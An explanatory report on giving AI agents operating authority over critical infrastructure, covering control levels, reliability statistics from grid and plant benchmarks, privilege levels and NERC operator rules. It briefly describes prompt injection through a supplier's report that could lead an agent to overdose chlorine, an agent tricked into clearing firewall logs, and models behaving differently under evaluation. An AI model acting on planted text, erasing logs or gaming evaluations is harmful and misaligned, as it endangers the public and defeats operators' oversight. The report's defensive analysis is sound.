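# AI agents as operators of critical infrastructure: privileges, interlocks and fall-back

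## Infrastructure control systems and where an AI agent would act

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisation behind services that a society cannot easily do without, such as electricity, drinking water, railways and fuel pipelines. People in control rooms run it alongside a great deal of automatic machinery, and their commands start pumps, open circuit breakers and stop trains. Machine learning has supported this work for years, mostly by forecasting and spotting faults. Before an owner lets an AI agent give the commands itself, somebody has to decide what the agent may control, which independent mechanisms can block it, who approves its actions, and how the service continues when the agent is off.

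Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) counts factory controls, building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks as OT. A draft revision, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), keeps the definition and expands the introduction to cover more sectors, including water and wastewater. NIST released the draft on 21 September 2026 and is accepting comments until 30 November.

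### One command, from the control room to the pump and back

The example here is an invented water works that supplies a town. All its numbers are invented too, and they are round to keep the sums easy.

The works stores treated water in a tank with an area of 1,000 square metres and a depth of 5 m. Water flows in at 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and the delivery pumps can send out up to 1,500. The minimum safe level is 1.5 m. The works doses chlorine at 2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) to kill germs, and a concentration above 4 mg/L counts as dangerous. A human operator now changes the dose twice a day. The AI agent the owners are considering would change it 200 times a day, about once every seven minutes.

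Suppose the town wakes up and the operator wants to raise delivery from 900 to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. She types 1,200 on a control-room screen as the set point, the target for the equipment to reach and hold. The screen belongs to the supervisory system, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which is software that lets a control room monitor and command many sites at once. The supervisory system sends the set point by cable or radio to the controller at the pumps. A controller, which engineers often call a PLC (programmable logic controller), is an industrial computer that runs one piece of equipment by fixed logic.

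The controller reads a flow of 900 from the meter against a target of 1,200 and speeds up the motor. It keeps reading and correcting for as long as the target stands. NIST gives cycle times for such loops from milliseconds to minutes. Meanwhile, the supervisory system polls each site for its readings at fixed intervals, every 5 or every 60 seconds in NIST's example. After the next poll, the operator sees the new flow on her screen and knows that the pumps have responded.

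The operator set a target, and a simpler machine, the controller, ran the pump to meet it. An AI agent in her position would act the same way. The controller will work toward any target within the range it accepts, without checking whether 1,200 is sensible for this town on this morning. The operator knows about the tank only from sensor readings, which may be a minute old. An agent would depend on the same readings, but unlike her, it could not walk over and look into the tank.

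Some parts of a plant don't need a control loop that corrects itself. NIST distinguishes three control modes, and the chlorine doser could run in any of them. In open loop, it pumps at a fixed rate regardless of the chlorine meter's reading. In closed loop, it adjusts the rate according to that reading. In manual mode, a person controls the doser completely.

### The Purdue levels

Control engineers usually describe the layers of a plant with the Purdue model. A group at Purdue University developed it in the early 1990s to define how industrial control systems should relate to business networks, according to SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*. The model later gained six numbered levels, from the physical devices at 0 to the company's offices at 4 and 5.

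In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which includes a table that sorts uses of AI by these levels. The following is a rough version of that table, with the invented water works added.

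| Level | What sits there | In the invented water works | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Level gauge, flow meter, chlorine meter, pumps | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers | The industrial computers at the pumps and the chlorine doser | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The control-room screens and their server | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
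| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The archive of measurements, maintenance planning | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, purchasing, e-mail | Language models and agents for business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (the kind behind chatbots) at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. A predictive model here has a narrow job, such as learning from past readings how a healthy bearing sounds and flagging one that sounds different. The table comes close to letting a model act on equipment only at level 1. At levels 2 and 3, the model advises and a person decides. The table mentions agents by name only at the office levels.

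The table describes what was typical in late 2025 and does not prohibit any use, although elsewhere in the same document the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An agent that set the chlorine dose would be giving commands at level 2, well below where the table places agents. A language model running on an office server or in a data centre abroad can act at level 2 once it has a working login to the supervisory system. Because the levels show where software sits, an owner who wants to know what an agent can do must also check where its commands arrive.

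### Automatic operation is old

For decades, some parts of the infrastructure have run without people making every decision, and people could not make them all.

The clearest case is the protective relay, a device that watches the voltage and current on a power line. Lightning or a broken insulator can cause a short circuit with currents high enough to wreck equipment. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes how the relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line. No one has to approve the disconnection. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* documents a fault on a line of the utility PNM in which the relay at one end operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault was gone after 24.36. Nearly all of that time was spent physically opening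 the breaker. This relay was unusually fast, but even the ordinary "high-speed" class has to operate in under 50 milliseconds, according to Electrical Engineering Portal's *Transmission line protection relaying*.

While relays disconnect equipment, other automatic systems adjust it continuously, for example to control the grid's frequency. Alternating current in North America should run at 60 hertz (cycles a second). The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and rises when they draw less. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) sets out the defences in order of speed. Governors on the generators respond first, within milliseconds to seconds. They stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control, a central program that typically collects readings every two to six seconds, does this over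 a span of minutes by signalling power stations to raise or lower their output. Human dispatchers work alongside it, and arranging reserves for the next mishap can take hours.

The central program is less mysterious than it sounds. It computes a figure called the area control error, which, without its small correction terms, is

(actual outflow − scheduled outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

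where the outflows are in megawatts and B is a fixed negative number that expresses how much the area must help to steady the frequency. NERC gives an example. An area with B at −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz has bought 300 megawatts and is in fact drawing 310, while the frequency stands at 60.01. The error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, which is −10 + 5, or −5 megawatts. The area should generate 5 megawatts more. That looks wrong at first, because the frequency is already slightly high, but anyone with a pencil can check why the program would ask for it.

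Fully automatic metros have existed for more than 35 years, according to UITP, the international association of public transport operators. In 2023, 1,686 km of metro line ran without needing staff on the train, according to a count by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger reported in Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. Driverless metro made up only 9% of all metro track, so the technology is established but most cities have yet to adopt it. Five cities, including Copenhagen and Vancouver, run their whole metro this way, according to UITP's *Explore Public Transport Data from 53 Cities Worldwide*.

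### What an agent adds

Machines already act without a person all the time, including in systems that are faster and have more at stake than a chlorine doser, so this cannot be the only objection to an AI operator. An AI operator differs from those machines in how it chooses its actions.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. CISA has a similar definition, but its broadest use of "AI" also includes the fixed logic of ordinary controllers, so "AI-enabled plant" can mean almost anything. Engineers choose a relay's settings in advance for the range of conditions they consider credible, and the relay takes one fixed action when a reading crosses a threshold. An agent gets an objective, such as "keep the water safe and the power bill low", then works out a series of steps and uses tools to carry them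 out. It can query the archive, run a forecast, read a maintenance report, write a short program or send a set point.

Suppose a storm muddies the river on the same night that a water main bursts and the power company asks for lower consumption. Nobody has programmed the controllers for that combination, so they will hold their set points, raise alarms and leave a person to work out a response. An agent could also work one out. It might cut delivery to the damaged district, let the tank level fall for two hours and raise the chlorine dose in the meantime. That plan might be excellent, but no engineer wrote it down or tested it beforehand. The agent is useful on such a night because it can devise new plans, and for the same reason nobody can list its possible actions in advance.

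Language models are also harder to test than relays. An engineer can feed a relay a certain current on a test bench and expect the same response every time. According to CISA, developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. Older equipment also fails, and a badly set relay will disconnect a healthy line. But an engineer can usually trace that mistake to a setting and correct it, while the reasons behind a language model's decision are much harder to recover.

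Conventional automation has mostly taken over fast, narrow jobs, leaving people the slow, broad ones that require weighing several aims at once. NIST gives air traffic control as an example of a system too complex for preset rules alone. AI agents are candidates for this slow, broad work.

### Milliseconds and hours

An AI agent is too slow for some jobs. CISA warns that an AI system may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, which matters most when the system takes an active part in control. A language model that takes even one second to answer would take about 40 times as long as PNM's relay and breaker together took to clear the fault.

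A water system changes much more slowly. With the delivery pumps at their maximum of 1,500 cubic metres an hour and an inflow of 1,000, the tank at the invented works loses 500 cubic metres an hour. The tank has an area of 1,000 square metres, so the level drops by half a metre an hour and takes seven hours to fall from a full 5 m to the minimum of 1.5 m. If the inflow fails completely while the pumps keep running, the level drops by 1.5 m an hour and reaches the minimum in two hours and twenty minutes. Even then, a person has time to see an alarm, ring a colleague and drive to the site.

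At a water works, an agent's mistakes in controlling the tank level are fairly easy to correct, provided that the level gauge is accurate. Mistakes in chlorine dosing are more serious, because anything more than double the normal dose is dangerous and water that has already left for the town cannot be recalled. Dosing decisions are also more frequent. A supervisor who has seven hours can easily correct one bad pumping order, but a new dose every seven minutes, day and night, leaves little time to consider each one.

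### Functional safety and security

Infrastructure control involves both functional safety and security, which the everyday word "safe" does not distinguish. Functional safety is the protection of people and equipment that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Security is protection against deliberate or unauthorised interference with systems and data.

Functional safety deals with failures that happen without an attack. Suppose the level gauge in the tank sticks at 4 m. The pumps keep running and the real level falls below 1.5 m, while the screen still shows a safe level. The classic remedy would be an interlock, in this case a second gauge with its own wiring that stops the pumps at the minimum level whatever the first gauge shows.

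In a security failure, someone might steal a technician's password, log in from outside and set the chlorine dose to 10 mg/L. Every device still works as its maker intended, so the remedies are different: better logins, fewer remote connections and a network that outsiders cannot reach.

Relay engineers use the word "security" differently. NERC uses "dependability" to mean the certainty that a relay operates when it should, and "security" to mean the certainty that it does not operate when it shouldn't. A relay that cuts off a healthy line has had a security failure in this sense, even if no intruder was involved.

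Engineers can estimate from experience how often gauges of one type stick, but they can't estimate attacks the same way, because an attacker chooses the moment and may target the second gauge first. NIST lists interference with safety systems among the possible effects of an attack on operational technology (OT). An AI agent makes accidents and attacks harder to tell apart. CISA names prompt injection as a risk specific to AI, in which someone plants text where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. A sentence hidden in a supplier's maintenance report could lead the agent to raise the dose through the proper screens, using its own valid login. The water would be as dangerous as it would be after an honest mistake by the agent, and the log would look much the same.

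## How reliable AI operators are, and how much testing could show it

An AI system has been adjusting two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since early 2022. The valves belong to a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point, and the product is butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady while the plant uses as much waste heat as it can in place of fresh steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly cooling the air. Conventional automation could not manage this, so operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global's account of a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials.

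The control-system maker Yokogawa supplied the AI. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to choose the actions that score well. According to Yokogawa (2022), the program learned on a simulator. Engineers then checked the trained model against old operating records, including times when something had gone wrong, and against live readings. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, Sakura said, operators read the AI's proposals and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the AI moved the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned.

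According to Sakura, nobody had to take over by hand during those 35 days, and all of the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of testing, and claimed that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and caused no problems. Sakura reported in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems. These claims all come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage. None of the accounts includes a log of the AI's actions or a count of how often a limit or an interlock had to stop one. Still, a company is unlikely to keep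 a system in production for four years if it works badly, so the basic claim is believable.

The claim is also narrow. The AI controls two valves, keeps the level within 5% of a target, and saves steam where it can. Google's use of AI to cool data centres is similarly specialised. The owners of the invented water works are considering an agent that would read maintenance reports and devise its own plans, and four years of good valve settings are weak evidence of how reliably it would do that.

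### Tests on simulated grids and plants

RTE, the French transmission grid operator, runs a contest series called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants' programs operate a simulated grid. The 2020 contest tested how well the programs coped with unpredictable renewable output and sudden line disconnections. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' retrospective, describes one of the winning solutions as a "super-human performance demonstration". It also reports that the machine-learning entries stayed robust over long periods, which the organisers had not seen from hand-written expert systems or from optimisation methods that ran short of computing time.

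In the 2023 contest, programs ran a synthetic grid through forced outages for a week at a time (*Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation*, 2024). They had to avoid blackouts while keeping costs and carbon emissions low. Artelys, which entered the contest, gives the time step as five minutes in its *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), so each week had 2,016 decision points. The contests are good evidence that a program can find useful moves on a model of a grid, but no entry has opened a real breaker in them.

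Language-model agents have now taken similar tests, also on simulators. In *RestoreBench*, Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave agents a failed grid calculation to repair. Engineers routinely calculate the voltages and flows on a grid, and the calculation can fail to find a solution when the grid is short of reactive power, which holds up the voltage. The agents could change generator voltages, transformer settings and a few switchable devices in at most ten small steps. On a grid with 89 nodes, five of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved all 46 cases when they could try each step on the simulator first. Without that feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% and Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8%.

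The test that produced the perfect score was easier than control-room work. Mansutti and colleagues kept only cases with a known solution of ten steps or fewer, did not require normal voltages across the grid to count a case as a success, and ran each case once. On a different repair task, GridDebugAgent, an agent that tries to clear violations of a grid's limits after equipment outages, fixed only 17 of 39 scenarios. Its success rate fell from 61.5% on a grid with 14 nodes to 23.1% on one with 57, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026). The testers re-ran the simulator to check each repair instead of relying on the agent's claim of success. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), another benchmark for grid studies, follows the same principle.

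Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, studied a setting closer to a working control room. They built an assistant for the Greek transmission grid and tested it on a digital twin, a computer model of the grid supplied with real past measurements. The assistant completed 93.7% of 590 runs. It mainly advises operators by running analyses and answering questions, and it needs an operator's approval for anything that has an effect outside the conversation.

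*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with 20 different faults, such as a stopped pump or weakened cooling. Without an agent, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With three of the four language models tested, it shut down in only 5 to 8 when some form of check reviewed the model's actions first. The fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 shutdowns without a check and 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed its actions. All four models were small, so larger ones might do better. But in four scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have prevented a shutdown.

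Researchers are proposing agents for water supply too, among them *WaterAdmin* (2026), which is about optimising water distribution in a community.

Grid operators have been more cautious. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, listed two current uses of machine learning in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual market prices. Neither controls equipment. ERCOT hopes that machine learning will eventually advise operators in real time, but considers language models too unreliable for critical applications without expert oversight. That assessment dates from August 2025, a year before Mansutti and colleagues' results, and the models have improved since. But none of the language-model agents in these tests has moved from a simulator to live equipment.

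### From success rates to dangerous actions

Researchers often report the general ability of AI agents as the length of task an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to track progress, but a plant needs a much higher success rate. At 80%, the agent at the invented water works would get 40 of its 200 daily dose changes wrong, and at the Greek assistant's 93.7% it would still get about 13 wrong.

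Most failures in these tests would not hurt anyone. In several of the Greek runs, the assistant listed the data tables it had searched when the user wanted the names it found in them. In most of the shutdowns in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the protective system worked as intended, and the plant lost money but reached a safe state. Subtracting the success rate from 100% therefore does not give the rate of dangerous actions. To measure that, the owner has to define a dangerous action and count such actions separately. For the water works, a dangerous action could be any order that would push the chlorine above 4 mg/L.

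Suppose the owners decide to accept fewer than one dangerous action in 100,000. At that limit, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would produce a dangerous dose about every 500 days. The human operator makes two changes a day, so at the same rate she would produce one about every 137 years. An agent that acts 100 times as often as a human operator has to be 100 times as reliable per action to be as safe per year.

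### How many clean actions it takes

Testers can work out how much a clean record proves with a short calculation. Let p be the unknown chance that any one action is dangerous, and assume that it is the same every time and that the actions are independent of one another. The chance that n actions in a row are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck of one in twenty, and take as the upper bound the value of p for which

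(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be below 5%.

The perfect score in *RestoreBench* covers only 46 cases, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/46, or about 6.5%, and the test cannot rule out an agent that fails one case in 16. Mylonas and colleagues apply the same method to their safety rules, such as the rule that no action with outside effects runs without approval. A layer of ordinary software enforced these rules around four different models, and none of the 1,416 runs broke them. That puts the compliance rate at 99.79% or better, which still allows about one violation in 470 runs.

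For the water works at 200 actions a day, the numbers come out as follows.

| Dangerous actions to rule out | How often that rate would produce one | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Every 5 days | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every 50 days | 30,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | Every 500 days | 300,000 | 1,500 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Every 5,000 days | 3,000,000 | 15,000 days |

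Showing a rate below one dangerous action in 100,000 takes 1,500 days, or just over four years, if no dangerous action occurs during the test. If one does, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the test has to run for about 2,370 days in total. Meeting the target in the last row would take 41 years.

### Why the evidence wears out

The calculation assumes that every action carries the same risk, but in real operation the risk varies. On a quiet day, 200 doses are almost the same decision made 200 times. Mylonas and colleagues note that repeated runs of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation, so their own bound holds only for the benchmark under the conditions they tested.

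Suppose five storms a year muddy the river badly enough to make dosing difficult. In 1,500 days the agent meets about 20 of them. If it handles all 20 well, the bound on its failure rate is 3/20, or 15% per storm, even with 300,000 clean actions in the logbook. Some situations are rarer still. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, note that grid staff must stay competent at some high-impact tasks that they may never have to perform in their careers. No practical period of live testing would cover those tasks.

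Updating the model causes a different problem, because the existing record covers only the old version. The new version may well be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. An owner who updates the agent every six months and restarts the count each time collects about 36,500 actions per version, which is enough to rule out error rates of one in 12,000 or higher, but not lower ones.

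Even an unchanged model can become less reliable when the software around it changes. Mansutti and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3.2 as a single agent and as three cooperating agents. On the 89-node grid, the success rate fell from 63.0% with one agent to 15.2% with three, mostly because the model failed to produce its answer in the format the surrounding program required. The owner of a water works could cause a similar drop by changing the supervisory system's menus. A new pump, a different chlorine supplier or a rewritten instruction to the agent would also be reasons to ask how much of the old evidence still applies.

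Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They were thinking of software such as the flight controls of airliners, for which the target was one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. No one can test for that long. They also put the value of a clean record in a way that is easier to picture than an upper bound. Start with no opinion at all about the failure rate, so that every value is equally likely. After n clean actions, the chance that the next m are clean as well is

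(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this probability is about one half. After four years without a dangerous dose, the owners of the water works could claim only a 50% chance of another four such years, and about an 80% chance of one more. An owner with good independent grounds for trusting the agent could start from a more favourable assumption, but much of the confidence would then come from those grounds rather than from the test, and somebody would have to examine them as carefully as the test results.

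### Simulation, proof and experience

The 300,000 actions could instead be run on a simulator, and neither time nor money would be much of an obstacle. Mansutti and colleagues spent about $978 on 1,932 runs, or 51 cents each, so 300,000 runs would cost around $150,000. A typical run with GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent took 92.5 seconds. At that speed, 300,000 runs would take 321 days one after another, or a little over three days with a hundred running in parallel. A simulator can also produce a storm every hour, far more often than storms occur on the river.

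The resulting bound, though, applies only to the simulator. Suppose that one real situation in 1,000 is unlike anything in the simulator, perhaps because a gauge sticks in a way that nobody modelled, and that the agent acts dangerously in one of every ten such situations. The real rate is then at least one in 10,000, ten times the target, however many simulated runs were clean. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge a related limit. One of their checks predicts the effect of an action by running a copy of the plant for 30 minutes, and the copy uses the same equations and starting state as the simulated plant it protects. The operators of a real plant have only an approximate model of it. Simulation is very good at finding failures and comparing versions of an agent, and it can justify moving to a cautious live trial, but it cannot replace that trial.

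Engineers can use a formal proof to show, without counting test results, that a program has a property such as "no order above 4 mg/L reaches the doser" for every possible input. This works for a small program with fixed logic, but not yet for the judgement of a large language model, partly because of the model's size and partly because nobody can specify the exact right dose for every possible night. The realistic target for a proof is therefore a simple program that stands between the agent and the equipment.

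Mylonas and colleagues' results fit this division of labour. Task success varied from 89.8% to 94.1% across the four models, while ordinary software enforced its rules every time. The test doesn't prove that the rules will always hold, but proving that is far easier than proving how a model will behave. Even then, a proof would only cover the rule as written, and the software would still enforce a limit of 4 mg/L if that were wrong for a town with old pipes. Vyas and Mercangöz say that their own rule-based checks establish compliance with a policy, not that the policy is correct.

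The remaining evidence is experience in use, and Yokkaichi is the best example here. If the AI there adjusts its valves as often as the operators did, every 15 minutes, it has made about 140,000 adjustments in four years. If none were dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous adjustments would be about one in 47,000, which is better than anything the language-model tests can support. This assumes that "no model-related problems" means "no dangerous actions", and that the model stayed the same. Yokogawa's accounts of whether the model changed are hard to reconcile. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, while Yokogawa's later customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown, and that staff were working on another. Restarting the count in April 2022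 would discard only a few weeks of evidence, but restarting it after any later update would discard more.

Owners could gather experience faster by sharing it. A hundred water works running the same agent would collect 300,000 actions in 15 days. Their rivers, pipes and gauges would have to be similar enough for one works' record to count for another, and a trial of 15 days in June would not test the agent in winter conditions. A flaw in the shared model would also reach all hundred towns at once. An owner can reduce the risk of the trial itself by having operators enter the agent's proposals by hand for the first months, as at Yokkaichi, but six months of this at one works would yield only about 36,500 actions.

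The Yokkaichi record also reflects the protections around the AI. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The model worked within rule-based limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. If one of those protections had stopped a bad valve movement without anyone noticing, the column would have kept running and the four-year record would look the same.

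## Treating an AI agent as a privileged operator

The AI at Yokkaichi could move only two valves, so any mistake it made was limited to those valves. An owner who can't prove that an agent is reliable can still decide which commands it can send. Utilities already make this decision about people. A grid dispatcher can black out a city, and the utility manages that risk with exams, background checks, personal logins and a procedure for revoking them. The obvious proposal is to put an AI agent under the same rules.

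### Privilege as the harm a command can do

In a plant, privilege is better measured by the harm a command can do before anybody can undo it than by administrator rights, the usual measure in office computing. Someone with full administrator rights over the archive at the invented water works can delete ten years of readings and the town's water stays clean, while someone with an ordinary login to the control-room screens can order 10 mg/L of chlorine. A privileged operator is therefore a person or program authorised to issue commands that can harm people, equipment or service. NERC's *PER-005-2*, a training standard for grid staff, similarly covers people who can operate transmission equipment on their own authority, whatever their job title.

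By this measure, the chlorine doser ranks above the delivery pumps, whose mistakes take hours to do harm.

Some commands can cause harm even though they don't move any equipment. If an agent raises the chlorine alarm threshold from 4 to 40 mg/L, the alarm won't sound for an overdose between those levels. Other commands are more harmful in combination. An agent that can stop the inflow to a full tank can bring it down to its minimum level in just under four hours while the pumps deliver a normal 900 cubic metres an hour. If the agent can also run the pumps at their maximum, this takes two hours and twenty minutes. An owner therefore has to assess the commands an agent will have both individually and together.

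The same language model could fill several roles at the works, depending on what its owner connects it to. As a tool, it would return an answer, such as a demand forecast, when a person runs it. As an adviser, it would propose commands for a person to send or ignore. It becomes a privileged operator when it both chooses commands and sends them to the equipment.

An AI agent is software, but it needs closer supervision than a program with a service account, which is a login for one fixed job, such as copying gauge readings to the archive every minute. Owners can supervise service accounts lightly when an engineer can read the program and list everything it will ever send. Nobody can do that for an agent, even after months in which it has done nothing wrong.

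### Five degrees of authority

Owners can choose levels of access between keeping the agent out and handing over the plant. The example in the table is chlorine dosing, on the assumption that the works' engineers accept any dose between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L.

| Degree | What the agent can do | Chlorine dosing at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See measurements and documents | Follows the chlorine meter |
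| Recommend | Propose a command for a person to enter or ignore | Suggests 2.2 mg/L, and the operator types it in |
| Act after approval | Prepare a command that other software holds until a person releases it | Queues 2.2 mg/L, and the operator presses a button |
| Act within limits | Send commands alone, inside a fixed range | Sets any dose from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L |
| Act freely | Send any command that the equipment accepts | Sets any dose that the doser can deliver |

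An owner should set an agent's level of privilege separately for each command, since the same agent may be safe to trust with running a pump but not with changing an alarm setting.

"Recommend" and "act after approval" feel similar to the operator, who says yes or no in both cases, but differ in security. An agent that only recommends has no login that can control equipment, so an attacker who takes it over can only give bad advice. With "act after approval", the agent can send commands to the doser, and safety depends on the software that holds them back and on the operator paying attention, which is hard to do 200 times a day.

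The Yokkaichi plant moved from "recommend", where operators typed in the AI's proposals for six months, to "act within limits". The assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid stays at "act after approval" for anything with an outside effect. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, recommends similar gradual progress, which it calls "graduated autonomy". The agencies want owners to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access, and to withdraw access after failures.

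### What NERC asks of human operators

NERC's mandatory rules for the people who run the North American grid are detailed enough to show what "the same rules" would mean. Its competence standard, *PER-003-2*, requires every real-time position that controls the main grid to be filled by an operator with a valid NERC certificate. For reliability coordinators, which watch over a wide area, NERC lists eight areas of competence, including emergency operations, voltage control and the balancing of supply and demand. It lists five for transmission operators and four for the balancing authorities that match generation to demand. An employer that leaves a position without a certified operator commits a "severe" violation, and NERC defines no milder grade for this.

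An uncertified person may do an operator's work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position. The certified operator remains ultimately responsible for the work.

Most of the trust and access rules in NERC's *CIP-004-7* apply to control systems that NERC classes as high-impact, and to medium-impact ones that outside networks can reach. Before granting access, the employer must confirm the person's identity, check seven years of criminal records and provide training on nine topics, including how to recognise a security incident. The employer repeats the training at least every 15 months and the background check every seven years. It grants access according to need, confirms every quarter that everyone with active access has an authorisation on record, and reviews every 15 months whether each account's privileges are still necessary.

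When someone leaves, the employer has 24 hours to remove their remote access and their right to enter secure areas unescorted. When someone changes roles, the employer has until the end of the day after it decides they no longer need the access. For high-impact systems, the employer also has 30 days to close a leaver's remaining personal accounts and change every shared account password the leaver knew. NERC evidently expects there to be shared accounts, though each one makes it harder to establish who did what.

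These rules will stay in force for some time. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards so that utilities can make more use of virtual machines. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-004 among them. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date the new versions take effect, so version 7 of CIP-004 should apply until then. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) describes version 8's change to the background check as an exception for emergencies, when first responders may need to enter a site before anyone can vet them.

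NERC wrote all of this for people. NERC's *Definition of System Operator* (2010) begins with "an individual at a control center", which leaves no obvious way for software to hold a certificate. The supervision clause comes closest to letting an agent do an operator's tasks, much as a trainee does, with a certified operator at the same desk who answers for the result. But the clause refers to "personnel", so an owner who relied on it would be arguing by analogy.

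### Which rules survive the transfer to software

Utilities trust people with dangerous commands because these rules are in place. The case for applying the same rules to an agent is that it would send the same commands, so they should make it trustworthy enough too. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that governance designed for people does not always translate well to autonomous agents. Whether a rule carries over to an agent depends on what must be true of the login's holder for it to work.

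Every rule in CIP-004 assumes that the person who passed the background check is the same person who later sits down at the desk, with much the same memory and habits. But an owner can start fifty copies of an AI agent under one login, and the vendor can replace the model behind that login overnight. Each running copy therefore needs its own identity, tied to a record of the exact model, instructions and tools. The agencies recommend a registry of approved agents and want systems to refuse any agent or cryptographic key missing from it. They also recommend attestation, which is cryptographic proof that software is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation can cover the program running on site, but if the model runs in a vendor's data centre, the owner still depends on the vendor to establish which version gave the answer.

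The deadlines for removing and reviewing access also have to be shorter for an agent. In the 24 hours that NERC allows for removing remote access, the human operator at the works would make two dose changes and the agent would make 200. The agent would make about 18,000 between quarterly reviews.

Certification assumes that a limited exam can demonstrate general competence. When a candidate answers some questions about voltage control correctly, the examiner infers that they could also handle questions that weren't on the exam. This inference is usually fair for people but much weaker for language models. In Mansutti and colleagues' test, splitting one model's work among three agents was enough to cause errors in the format of its answers. A human operator who understands reactive power does not make that kind of mistake. The agencies add that models may behave differently during an evaluation,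 so even a good exam result could mislead.

Part of NERC's training regime would still be useful. In *PER-005-2*, NERC expects each grid operator to keep a dated list of its own real-time tasks that matter for reliability. The owner of a waterworks could turn such a list into test cases and run all of them on every new version of the agent before giving it access, since a retest every 15 months would miss most updates.

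Human operators also know who may give them orders. The operator at the works would find it odd if a supplier's report contained a dosing order, and would probably ring the supplier. A language model receives the shift manager's instruction and the supplier's report as text in the same input, which is why prompt injection works. People fall for forged e-mails too, but one forged sentence could mislead every copy of an agent at once.

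Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. In one example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad write access to install updates. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

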